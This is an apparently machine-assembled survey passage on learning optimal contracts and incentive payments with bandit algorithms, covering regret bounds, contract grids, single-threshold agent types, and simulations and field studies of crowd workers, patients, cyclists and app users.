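The guarantee needs only that a larger increment for some quality makes work of at least that quality more likely overall, so workers don't have to be perfectly rational. But it compares the requester only with a chosen set of candidate contracts, such as those that pay in whole cents. Ho and colleagues could not show in general that a fine grid contains a contract nearly as good as the best one. The best contract may also pay less for better work, and their requester never considers such contracts.

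### Contracts with any payments

Grids are difficult to use because a small change to one payment can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. In the three-effort example, the contract that pays 3 for the best result leaves the agent indifferent between moderate and high effort. The agent chooses high effort, which earns the principal 3.5. Adding 0.01 to the payment for the mediocre result makes the agent slightly prefer moderate effort, and the principal's payoff falls to 2.495.

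Raising each payment by the same percentage of the principal's margin, as described earlier for general incentives, avoids the problem. With a raise of 1% of each margin, the payments become 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent still chooses high effort, and the principal earns 3.465, which is 99% of 3.5.

Every contract, then, has a safe direction, which points towards the contract that gives the agent the entire reward. Zhu and colleagues show that small deviations from this direction are also safe. If the principal moves a fraction α of the way and misses sideways by r, it loses at most about 2(α + r/α), which is of order ε when α = ε and r = ε². The nearly safe contracts therefore form a narrow cone, and the principal needs a list that contains at least one contract from every cone.

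Zhu and colleagues construct this list by drawing lines outward from the contract that hands over the entire reward. The lines are about ε² apart in angle, and the contracts on each line are ε apart. With m outcomes, there are about ε^(−2(m−1)) lines and 1/ε contracts per line, or ε^(−(2m−1)) contracts in all. The principal runs a standard bandit algorithm on the list. Balancing the loss of εT against the regret from exploring gives ε = T^(−1/(2m+1)) and total regret of

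√m × T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)),

up to logarithms. A grid with spacing ε² in every direction would need more contracts, and this is why the grid argument for three arms gave T^(7/8) instead of the T^(6/7) that Zhu and colleagues obtain.

They also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below order T^(1 − 1/(m+2)) in general. In the problem they use for the proof, every outcome except failure is worth the same to the principal. They divide the possible contracts into (1/ε)^m small cubes, and the agent takes a different action depending on which cube the contract is in. The actions are about equally profitable for the principal, except that one costs the agent less and is more profitable by about ε. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds per cube, so finding the best cube takes about (1/ε)^(m+2) rounds.

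Some later papers state this lower bound differently. Poiani and colleagues, for example, give it the same exponent as the upper bound, but Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker bound. The table shows how many rounds each bound implies before the average loss falls to 0.1, including the factor √m but no other constants.

| Outcomes m | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rounds needed at least | Rounds that are enough |
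|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(3/4) | T^(4/5) | 10^4 | 6 × 10^5 |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | T^(6/7) | 10^5 | 5 × 10^8 |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | T^(10/11) | 10^7 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | T^(20/21) | 10^12 | 3 × 10^31 |

Every agent in the hard problem has the same type, so the large numbers in the table come from the number of hidden actions, which is exponential in m, and not from a mix of agents. By comparison, the principal in Scheid and colleagues' model sees the agent's actions and needs only about 200 rounds to search ten arms.

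### What extra structure buys

The lower bound needs many actions, so Zhu and colleagues left open whether a principal could learn faster from an agent with only a few. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the same agent returns every round and has a constant number of actions, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal contract is polynomial in the number of outcomes. Regret is of order T^(4/5), up to logarithms. Poiani and colleagues give the full bound as m^n T^(4/5) for m outcomes and n actions. With ten outcomes and two actions, the bound on average loss falls to 0.1 after about 10^15 rounds, ignoring constants, which is far fewer than 3 × 10^31 but still too many to be useful.

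Chen and colleagues (2024), whose result Poiani and colleagues summarise, assume that effort affects results in a way that satisfies first-order stochastic dominance and a form of diminishing returns. The second condition requires an intermediate level of effort to do at least as well as a random mixture of a lower and a higher level with the same average cost. Regret is then of order m^(11/21) T^(20/21), up to logarithms. The exponent on T no longer depends on the number of outcomes, m, but it equals the exponent in Zhu and colleagues' bound when m is 10, so the extra assumptions improve the exponent only when there are more than ten outcomes.

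Zhu and colleagues get a better rate under a different pair of assumptions, that stochastic dominance holds and that the best contract leaves the principal a larger margin on better outcomes. An ordinary grid then works, because raising the payments a little more for better outcomes is safe. Regret is of order m T^(1 − 1/(m+2)), up to logarithms, which has the same exponent as their lower bound for general contracts.

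A third approach restricts how agents differ. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025) assume that an agent's type is a single number, its cost per unit of effort, drawn from a distribution whose density is at most β. According to Poiani and colleagues, regret is then β T^(3/4) times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. Because the density is limited, a small change in the contract makes few agents switch actions, so average responses change gradually, much as they do under Assumption 1.1.

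Seeing the agents' types would help much more than any of these assumptions. For a principal who observes the type after each round, Poiani and colleagues cite a bound of order √(mT) on the total loss over T rounds with m outcomes. With ten outcomes, the average loss would fall to 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Two levels of effort and one hidden number

Poiani and colleagues keep the single-number type but drop the limit on density and allow types to arrive in any order. Each agent either makes an effort or does not. Effort costs an agent of type θ, between 0 and 1, an amount θC, where C is the same for everyone. The principal knows C, the reward for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome with and without effort. It does not know the types and sees only the outcomes.

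The principal in this model knows much more than the one in Zhu and colleagues' model, who also has to learn the costs and probabilities. Like the principal who knows the best-response function in Liu and colleagues' model, it can calculate how any type would respond to any contract. But its list of possible types is infinite. An infinite list led to linear regret for a principal limited to single-arm incentives, even when it knew how every type responded. In this model, regret is of order T^(2/3) and does not depend on the number of outcomes.

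#### From many payments to one threshold

An agent makes an effort if doing so raises its expected payment by at least θC. Poiani and colleagues write this increase as λ, so the types that make an effort are exactly those up to λ/C. Many contracts produce the same λ, and the principal should always use the one with the lowest expected payment to an agent who makes an effort, a payment they call f(λ). The principal then only has to choose λ, however many outcomes there are.

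Poiani and colleagues plot an example with C = 1 and four outcomes. For each outcome, the last column shows how much a working agent's expected payment rises per unit that a payment on that outcome adds to λ.

| Outcome | Reward | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Cost per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | payment lowers λ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
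| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 |

Outcome 2 never occurs without effort, so paying for it is the cheapest way to reward effort. Paying 1 for outcome 2, the most the principal may pay for any outcome, raises λ to 0.1. To raise λ further, the principal must also pay for outcome 3, and above 0.2 it must pay for outcome 4. It never wants λ to exceed 0.23, because effort raises the expected reward by only 0.23, from 0.48 to 0.71.

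To get an agent of type 0.12 to work, for example, the principal pays 1 for outcome 2 and 0.2 for outcome 3. The expected payment is 0.14, so the principal earns 0.57, compared with 0.48 if it pays nothing and the agent makes no effort.

#### The uneven grid

Choosing too large a λ is safe, just as overpaying is safe in task pricing. If the principal raises λ from λ₁ to λ₂, it loses at most f(λ₂) − f(λ₁), whatever the agent's type. Before counting the higher payment, the principal gains from any agent who starts to work because of the increase.

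An even grid of values of λ may still be poor, because f can rise steeply. In the example, raising λ by 0.03 costs 0.03 near zero but 0.15 near the top of the range. There is no general limit on the slope, since an outcome may be almost as likely without effort as with it. Poiani and colleagues therefore space the grid so that f, not λ, rises by the same amount ε at each step. With ε = 0.05, the values of λ in the example are

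0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23.

The points are closer together where effort is more expensive to reward. Since f is never more than 1, the grid has at most about 1/ε points, regardless of the number of outcomes. The principal can compute each point with a small linear program.

The rest is the same as in the pricing problem, and regret is again of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the average loss per round falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds, whether there are ten outcomes or a thousand. The matching lower bound holds even when types are random and no single type has positive probability.

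#### A single fixed type

If the same agent returns every round, the principal can search for the agent's type and reduce regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. To test whether the type is at most some value θ, the principal offers the cheapest contract that would make type θ work. It repeats this offer for many rounds and counts the outcomes that are more likely with effort than without.

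In the example, outcomes 2, 3 and 4 together have a probability of 0.8 with effort and 0.5 without. The principal concludes that the agent is working if these outcomes occur more than 65% of the time. Running each test for about 300 rounds reduces the chance of a wrong answer to one in a million. With 20 tests, the search takes about 6,000 rounds, whereas a principal who saw the agent's choices would need 20 rounds.

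The first test checks whether the agent is worth motivating. In the example, motivating an agent with a type above 0.165 would cost the principal more than the extra 0.23 that its effort earns, so the principal should pay it nothing. If the type is lower, the principal continues with binary search and then offers the contract for its final estimate, raising every payment by a small fraction of the margin in case the estimate is slightly too low. An error of one millionth and a raise of 0.1% cost the principal about 0.002 per round, or 2,000 over a million rounds.

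Regret is √T instead of log T because effort may have very little effect on the outcomes. If the probabilities with and without effort differ by d in total, each test takes about 1/d² rounds, but choosing the wrong level of effort loses only about d per round. The search therefore loses about 1/d, up to logarithms. When d is below 1/√T, the principal does not search and pays nothing, which loses at most about dT, and so at most about √T. The loss is largest when d is about 1/√T. Poiani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order √T.

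It is an open question whether regret can remain independent of the number of outcomes when the agent has three or more actions. A single threshold no longer describes the agent's choice in that case.

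## Simulations and studies with real people

Liu and colleagues report no experiments, so evidence beyond their proofs has to come from related models. Their impossibility result would also be awkward to simulate. The problem involving D must allow D to be any real number between 0.7 and 0.71, but the standard double-precision format can store only about 9 × 10^13 numbers in that range. Both types move to arm 1 once the offer passes D, so a simulated principal using binary search can halve the range of possible values of D after nearly every choice. It would find the stored D exactly in about 50 rounds and do well from then on.

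Simulations are more useful for algorithms that have guarantees, because they can show how well an algorithm works long before its guarantee takes effect.

### Random Stackelberg games

Balcan and colleagues (2025) tested their linear-bandit method on Stackelberg games with randomly generated payoffs. The main experiment had four types of follower, and the leader and followers each had four actions. In each round, the follower and a context of two numbers were drawn at random. The leader knew every type's payoffs and saw the follower's action, but not the follower's type. Over 200 rounds, averaged across 10 runs, the method did clearly better than a leader who chose commitments at random.

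Beating a random leader is weak evidence, because a leader who stopped learning after a few rounds and kept to a reasonable commitment could also do it and would still have linear regret. A second experiment is more informative because it includes the earlier method of Harris and colleagues, which plays a few commitments repeatedly to estimate how followers respond and then relies on those estimates. This experiment had five types, three actions for each player and 2,000 rounds, again with 10 runs. The followers' payoffs did not depend on the context, since the earlier method cannot handle payoffs that do. Balcan and colleagues tuned the earlier method to perform as well as possible, but their own method still did significantly better. This is consistent with the proofs, which show that the new method's regret bound grows more slowly.

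The simulations also show how conservative the proven bounds are. With four types and the algorithm's free parameter set to 1, the explicit regret bound in Balcan and colleagues' proof is about 6,400 after 200 rounds. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so regret over 200 rounds cannot exceed 400. The bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 270,000 rounds, more than a thousand times the length of the main experiment.

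### Simulated crowd workers

Ho and colleagues simulated the requester who pays for quality without seeing effort. High-quality work is worth 1 and low-quality work 0.3. A worker who makes an effort produces high-quality work 80% of the time, and one who doesn't always produces low-quality work at no cost. If c is the cost of effort, a worker makes an effort when the bonus for high quality is at least c/0.8. Every simulated worker therefore has a threshold, and the three markets in the study differ in how the thresholds vary:

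- In the uniform market, each worker's cost is a random number between 0 and 1.
- In the homogeneous market, all workers have the same cost, which changes from run to run.
- In the two-type market, each worker has one of two costs with equal probability.

In the uniform market, the best bonus is 0.35, which earns the requester about 0.378 per task, compared with 0.30 for paying nothing, so the most that learning can gain is about 0.078 per task.

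Ho and colleagues compared AgnosticZooming with UCB1, a version of UCB, and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit algorithms that treat every contract on an even grid as a separate option. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Each algorithm ran 100 times in each market. After 5,000 workers, AgnosticZooming matched or beat both in every market and at every grid spacing, and its advantage was largest on fine grids.

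The reason is the number of contracts. With payments in steps of 0.02, there are 1,326 contracts that pay at least as much for better work, so a requester who tries them all equally has fewer than four workers for each. With steps of 0.08, which was close to the best spacing, there are 91 contracts and about 55 workers for each. AgnosticZooming can start with the fine grid because it skips most of its contracts. In a longer test with 50,000 workers, finer grids also led to higher payoffs by the end.

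An even grid did about as well as AgnosticZooming when its spacing suited the number of workers. Ho and colleagues point out that a real requester may not know that number or the right spacing. On a very coarse grid, with steps of 0.2, AgnosticZooming was slower at first but eventually reached the same payoff as the others.

A coarse grid does more harm when workers share a threshold. In the uniform market, with steps of 0.2, the best contract on the grid earns about 0.002 less per task than the best contract overall. In the homogeneous market, it earns about 0.04 less on average, because the requester usually has to pay everyone noticeably more than their common threshold. The shortfall is never large, since overpaying is safe in this problem. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about problems like the one with D.

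Ho and colleagues also changed the algorithms before testing them. UCB1 normally adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average payoff. After 5,000 rounds, this margin is about 4/√n for an option tried n times. They used 1/√n instead, and made a similar change to AgnosticZooming. Smaller margins reduce exploration and often work better in practice, but the proofs don't cover them. They chose the values after trying several in the same three markets, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, although they found that the exact values made little difference.

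### Simulated patients

Dogan and colleagues based their simulation on medical data. In it, a health service pays a patient to keep taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Every week from age 40 to age 80, or 2,100 weeks, the patient chooses one of four levels of adherence, centred on 5%, 25%, 60% and 90% of the prescribed doses. Taking a share δ of the doses is worth bδ − 4.07δ² dollars a week to the patient, where b is the benefit the patient perceives.

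Patients differ in b. Dogan and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.08 and a standard deviation of 12.98, to match a finding that over 45% of patients took almost none of their statins after 20 years. Under this formula, about 47% of patients choose the lowest level when nobody pays them. A patient with the average b chooses the 25% level and would need about $1.69 a week to reach the 90% level, while a patient whose b is one standard deviation below average would need about $12.55. The service's costs at each level of adherence come from a large study of real patients.

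The experiment varied how long the service made purely random offers at the start of treatment. The service also made occasional random offers later, so starting periods of 13, 19 and 26 weeks gave about 75, 104 and 136 weeks of random offers in total over the 40 years. Extending the starting period from 13 to 19 weeks reduced regret by about 71%, but extending it to 26 weeks made the results slightly worse. In most weeks, the patient chose the level the service was aiming for, and over time that was increasingly the best level for the service.

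The 71% comes from only ten simulated patients. Dogan and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with the same ten patients, so the repetitions show how much the algorithm's random choices affect the result, but not how much patients differ.

The simulation also doesn't establish how fast regret grows. Dogan and colleagues plot regret on a logarithmic scale and find the trend consistent with their bound of order √(T log T). But the algorithm's safety margin shrinks slowly. With a 19-week starting period, it falls by only about a fifth between week 210 and week 2,100, so the service overpays nearly as much per week in year 40 as in year 4.

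The service starts from scratch with each new patient, so it never deals with a mixture of hidden types. Each patient's preferences also stay fixed for 40 years, whereas the medical study that Dogan and colleagues adapted let adherence change randomly over time.

### Payments to real people

All these simulated agents respond exactly as the theory assumes. The simulations can show whether an algorithm copes with such agents in a realistic number of rounds, but finding out whether people behave the same way requires making them real offers.

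Singla, Santoni and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems*, tested a system that pays cyclists to redistribute shared bikes. Cyclists can pick up and return bikes at any station, so some stations run out while others fill up. The system sets payments with a regret-minimising learning method. Singla and colleagues first tested it in simulations based on a survey, then offered it through a smartphone app to users of a large bike-sharing scheme run by a public transport company. They believe it was the first system to use changing incentives to redistribute bikes in a real bike-sharing scheme.

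The deployment shows that a company can make offers to real customers, observe their responses and adjust. Measuring regret is harder, because nobody sees what a different payment would have achieved with the same cyclist on the same trip. To estimate it, the company would have to make each candidate offer to a random group of users at the same time.

The number of agents such a test needs depends on the number of offers. In the first example, with 30% type A agents, an offer of 0.6 always earns 0.4 and an offer of 0.3 earns 0.35 on average. A principal who offered 0.3 to about 165 agents would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a hundred candidate offers, the principal would need many thousands of agents, and most of them would get offers that were worse than the best one. Bandit algorithms are designed to avoid giving so many agents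 inferior offers.

A company may care more about improving on its current practice than about achieving low regret. Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, note that requesters often price tasks by rules of thumb. A learned price could beat a poor rule of thumb by a wide margin and still have linear regret.

Another approach is to experiment first and choose the payments afterwards. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) uses a randomised experiment in which a video app gave groups of users different financial rewards for uploading videos and gave a control group none. The groups had watched and uploaded similar amounts in the ten days before the experiment. The outcome was whether a user uploaded at least one video, which loses little information about less active users because only 9.53%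 of them post more than one video in a week. The researchers compared each reward level with the control group and used the experiment to test a method that learns personalised rewards.

Such an experiment suits a stable population. If the people who later receive the chosen rewards differ from those in the experiment, the estimates may no longer apply, and a principal who has stopped experimenting may not notice. An algorithm designed for adversarial arrivals keeps testing other offers, but this lowers the principal's payoff when the population is stable.

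### Thresholds or gradual responses

The theoretical results differ greatly between agents who switch at a threshold and agents who respond gradually. Liu and colleagues use everyday examples to motivate both kinds but give no measurements of either.

An experiment like the one on the video app measures the share of people who respond at each reward level. This share can rise steadily even if each person has a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds differ, so a steady rise doesn't show that individuals respond gradually.

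In Ho and colleagues' uniform market, every worker has a threshold, but the share who make an effort rises smoothly with the bonus, at 0.8 times the bonus up to a bonus of 1. A requester who sees each worker only once cannot tell this market from one in which all workers are identical and each decides afresh every day, making an effort with probability 0.8 times the bonus.

Offering the same worker a bonus of 0.3 on one day and 0.5 on another would separate them:

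| The worker makes an effort | Workers with thresholds | Identical workers who vary from day to day |
|---|---|---|
| on both days | 24% | 10% |
| only for 0.5 | 16% | 30% |
| only for 0.3 | 0% | 14% |
| on neither day | 60% | 46% |

In both markets, 24% of workers make an effort for 0.3 and 40% for 0.5. However, 14% of workers without a fixed threshold make an effort for 0.3 and then refuse to for 0.5, which workers with a fixed threshold never do.

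The difference matters if the mix of workers can change. Suppose a forum post attracts workers whose cost of effort is 0.4, so that their threshold is a bonus of 0.5. Raising the bonus from 0.49 to 0.51 would change the behavior of all of them, whereas it changed the behavior of only 1.6% of the original crowd. In the second market, the same increase changes the behavior of 1.6% of any group. Assumption 1.1 of Liu and colleagues requires each type to respond gradually, so it protects the principal however the mix changes. If the principal knows only that last month's crowd responded gradually as a whole, it is protected only if this month's thresholds are also spread out.

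A genuine jump in the crowd's response shows that at least one type's response jumps, because any mixture of gradual responses is gradual. But an experiment with only a few reward levels may not reveal a jump, because a sudden change between two tested levels looks the same as a steady rise.

Repeated offers to the same person also encourage strategic refusals, which depend as much on the later offers that person expects as on their threshold.

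*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies this kind of strategic behavior in a simulation of travellers who choose between cycling, public transport and driving. Each traveller has one of several hidden profiles and may imitate another. A regulator tries to infer the profile from 18 choices but records only whether the traveller cycled. The travellers choose according to the logit model, so the study assumes a gradual response and does not test for one. It uses a real cycling experiment only to set a weight in the model, so that the model's best payment for car-oriented travellers equals the experiment's £0.91 per bike trip. The simulation therefore cannot show whether £0.91 was a good amount.

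Gradual responses also make it harder to recognise a type. In an invented example, travellers with one profile cycle on 10% of trips and those with another on 20%. If the regulator guesses the second profile whenever a traveller cycles on at least three of 18 trips, it is wrong about 27% of the time for either profile. If the two profiles instead had different thresholds, a single offer between the two thresholds would tell honest travellers apart.

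### Comparing the evidence with the proofs

The studies differ in who responds, in how those people or simulated agents choose, and in the order in which they arrive.

| Study | Who responds | Response | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues (2025) | simulated followers of 4 or 5 types | exact best response | random |
| Ho and colleagues | simulated workers | thresholds | random |
| Dogan and colleagues | simulated patients | thresholds | one patient for 2,100 weeks |
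| *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* | simulated travellers | logit | one traveller for 18 choices |
| Singla and colleagues | bike-sharing users | real behavior | as they came |
| *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* | video app users | real behavior | random groups |

In simulations, the algorithms compared with one another as the proofs predict. The method with the better proven rate did better in the Stackelberg games, and in the crowdsourcing markets a grid that was too fine slowed down the standard algorithms. But the algorithms usually needed far fewer rounds than the guarantees require.

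None of the simulations tests adversarial arrivals, the main feature of Liu and colleagues' model. Random arrivals can make an unsafe algorithm look safe. For example, UCB1 makes no random choices, so by Hartline's argument some problems have an order of arrivals that gives it linear regret. But 5,000 randomly drawn workers have practically no chance of arriving in that order. A simulation could deliberately build such a sequence, or change the mix of types repeatedly during a run.

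Real users do not arrive in a random order, but a field deployment shows how an algorithm performed on only one sequence of arrivals. The guarantee for arbitrary sequences can therefore come only from the proof.

Liu and colleagues' algorithms for greedy agents rely on a list of types. A researcher could test such a list by estimating it from one group of real people, using it to set payments for another group, and counting how often someone responds in a way that no type on the list would. None of these studies does this. None compares payments on several arms with payments on a single arm either, although the proofs suggest that paying on several arms would protect a principal whose list is slightly wrong.
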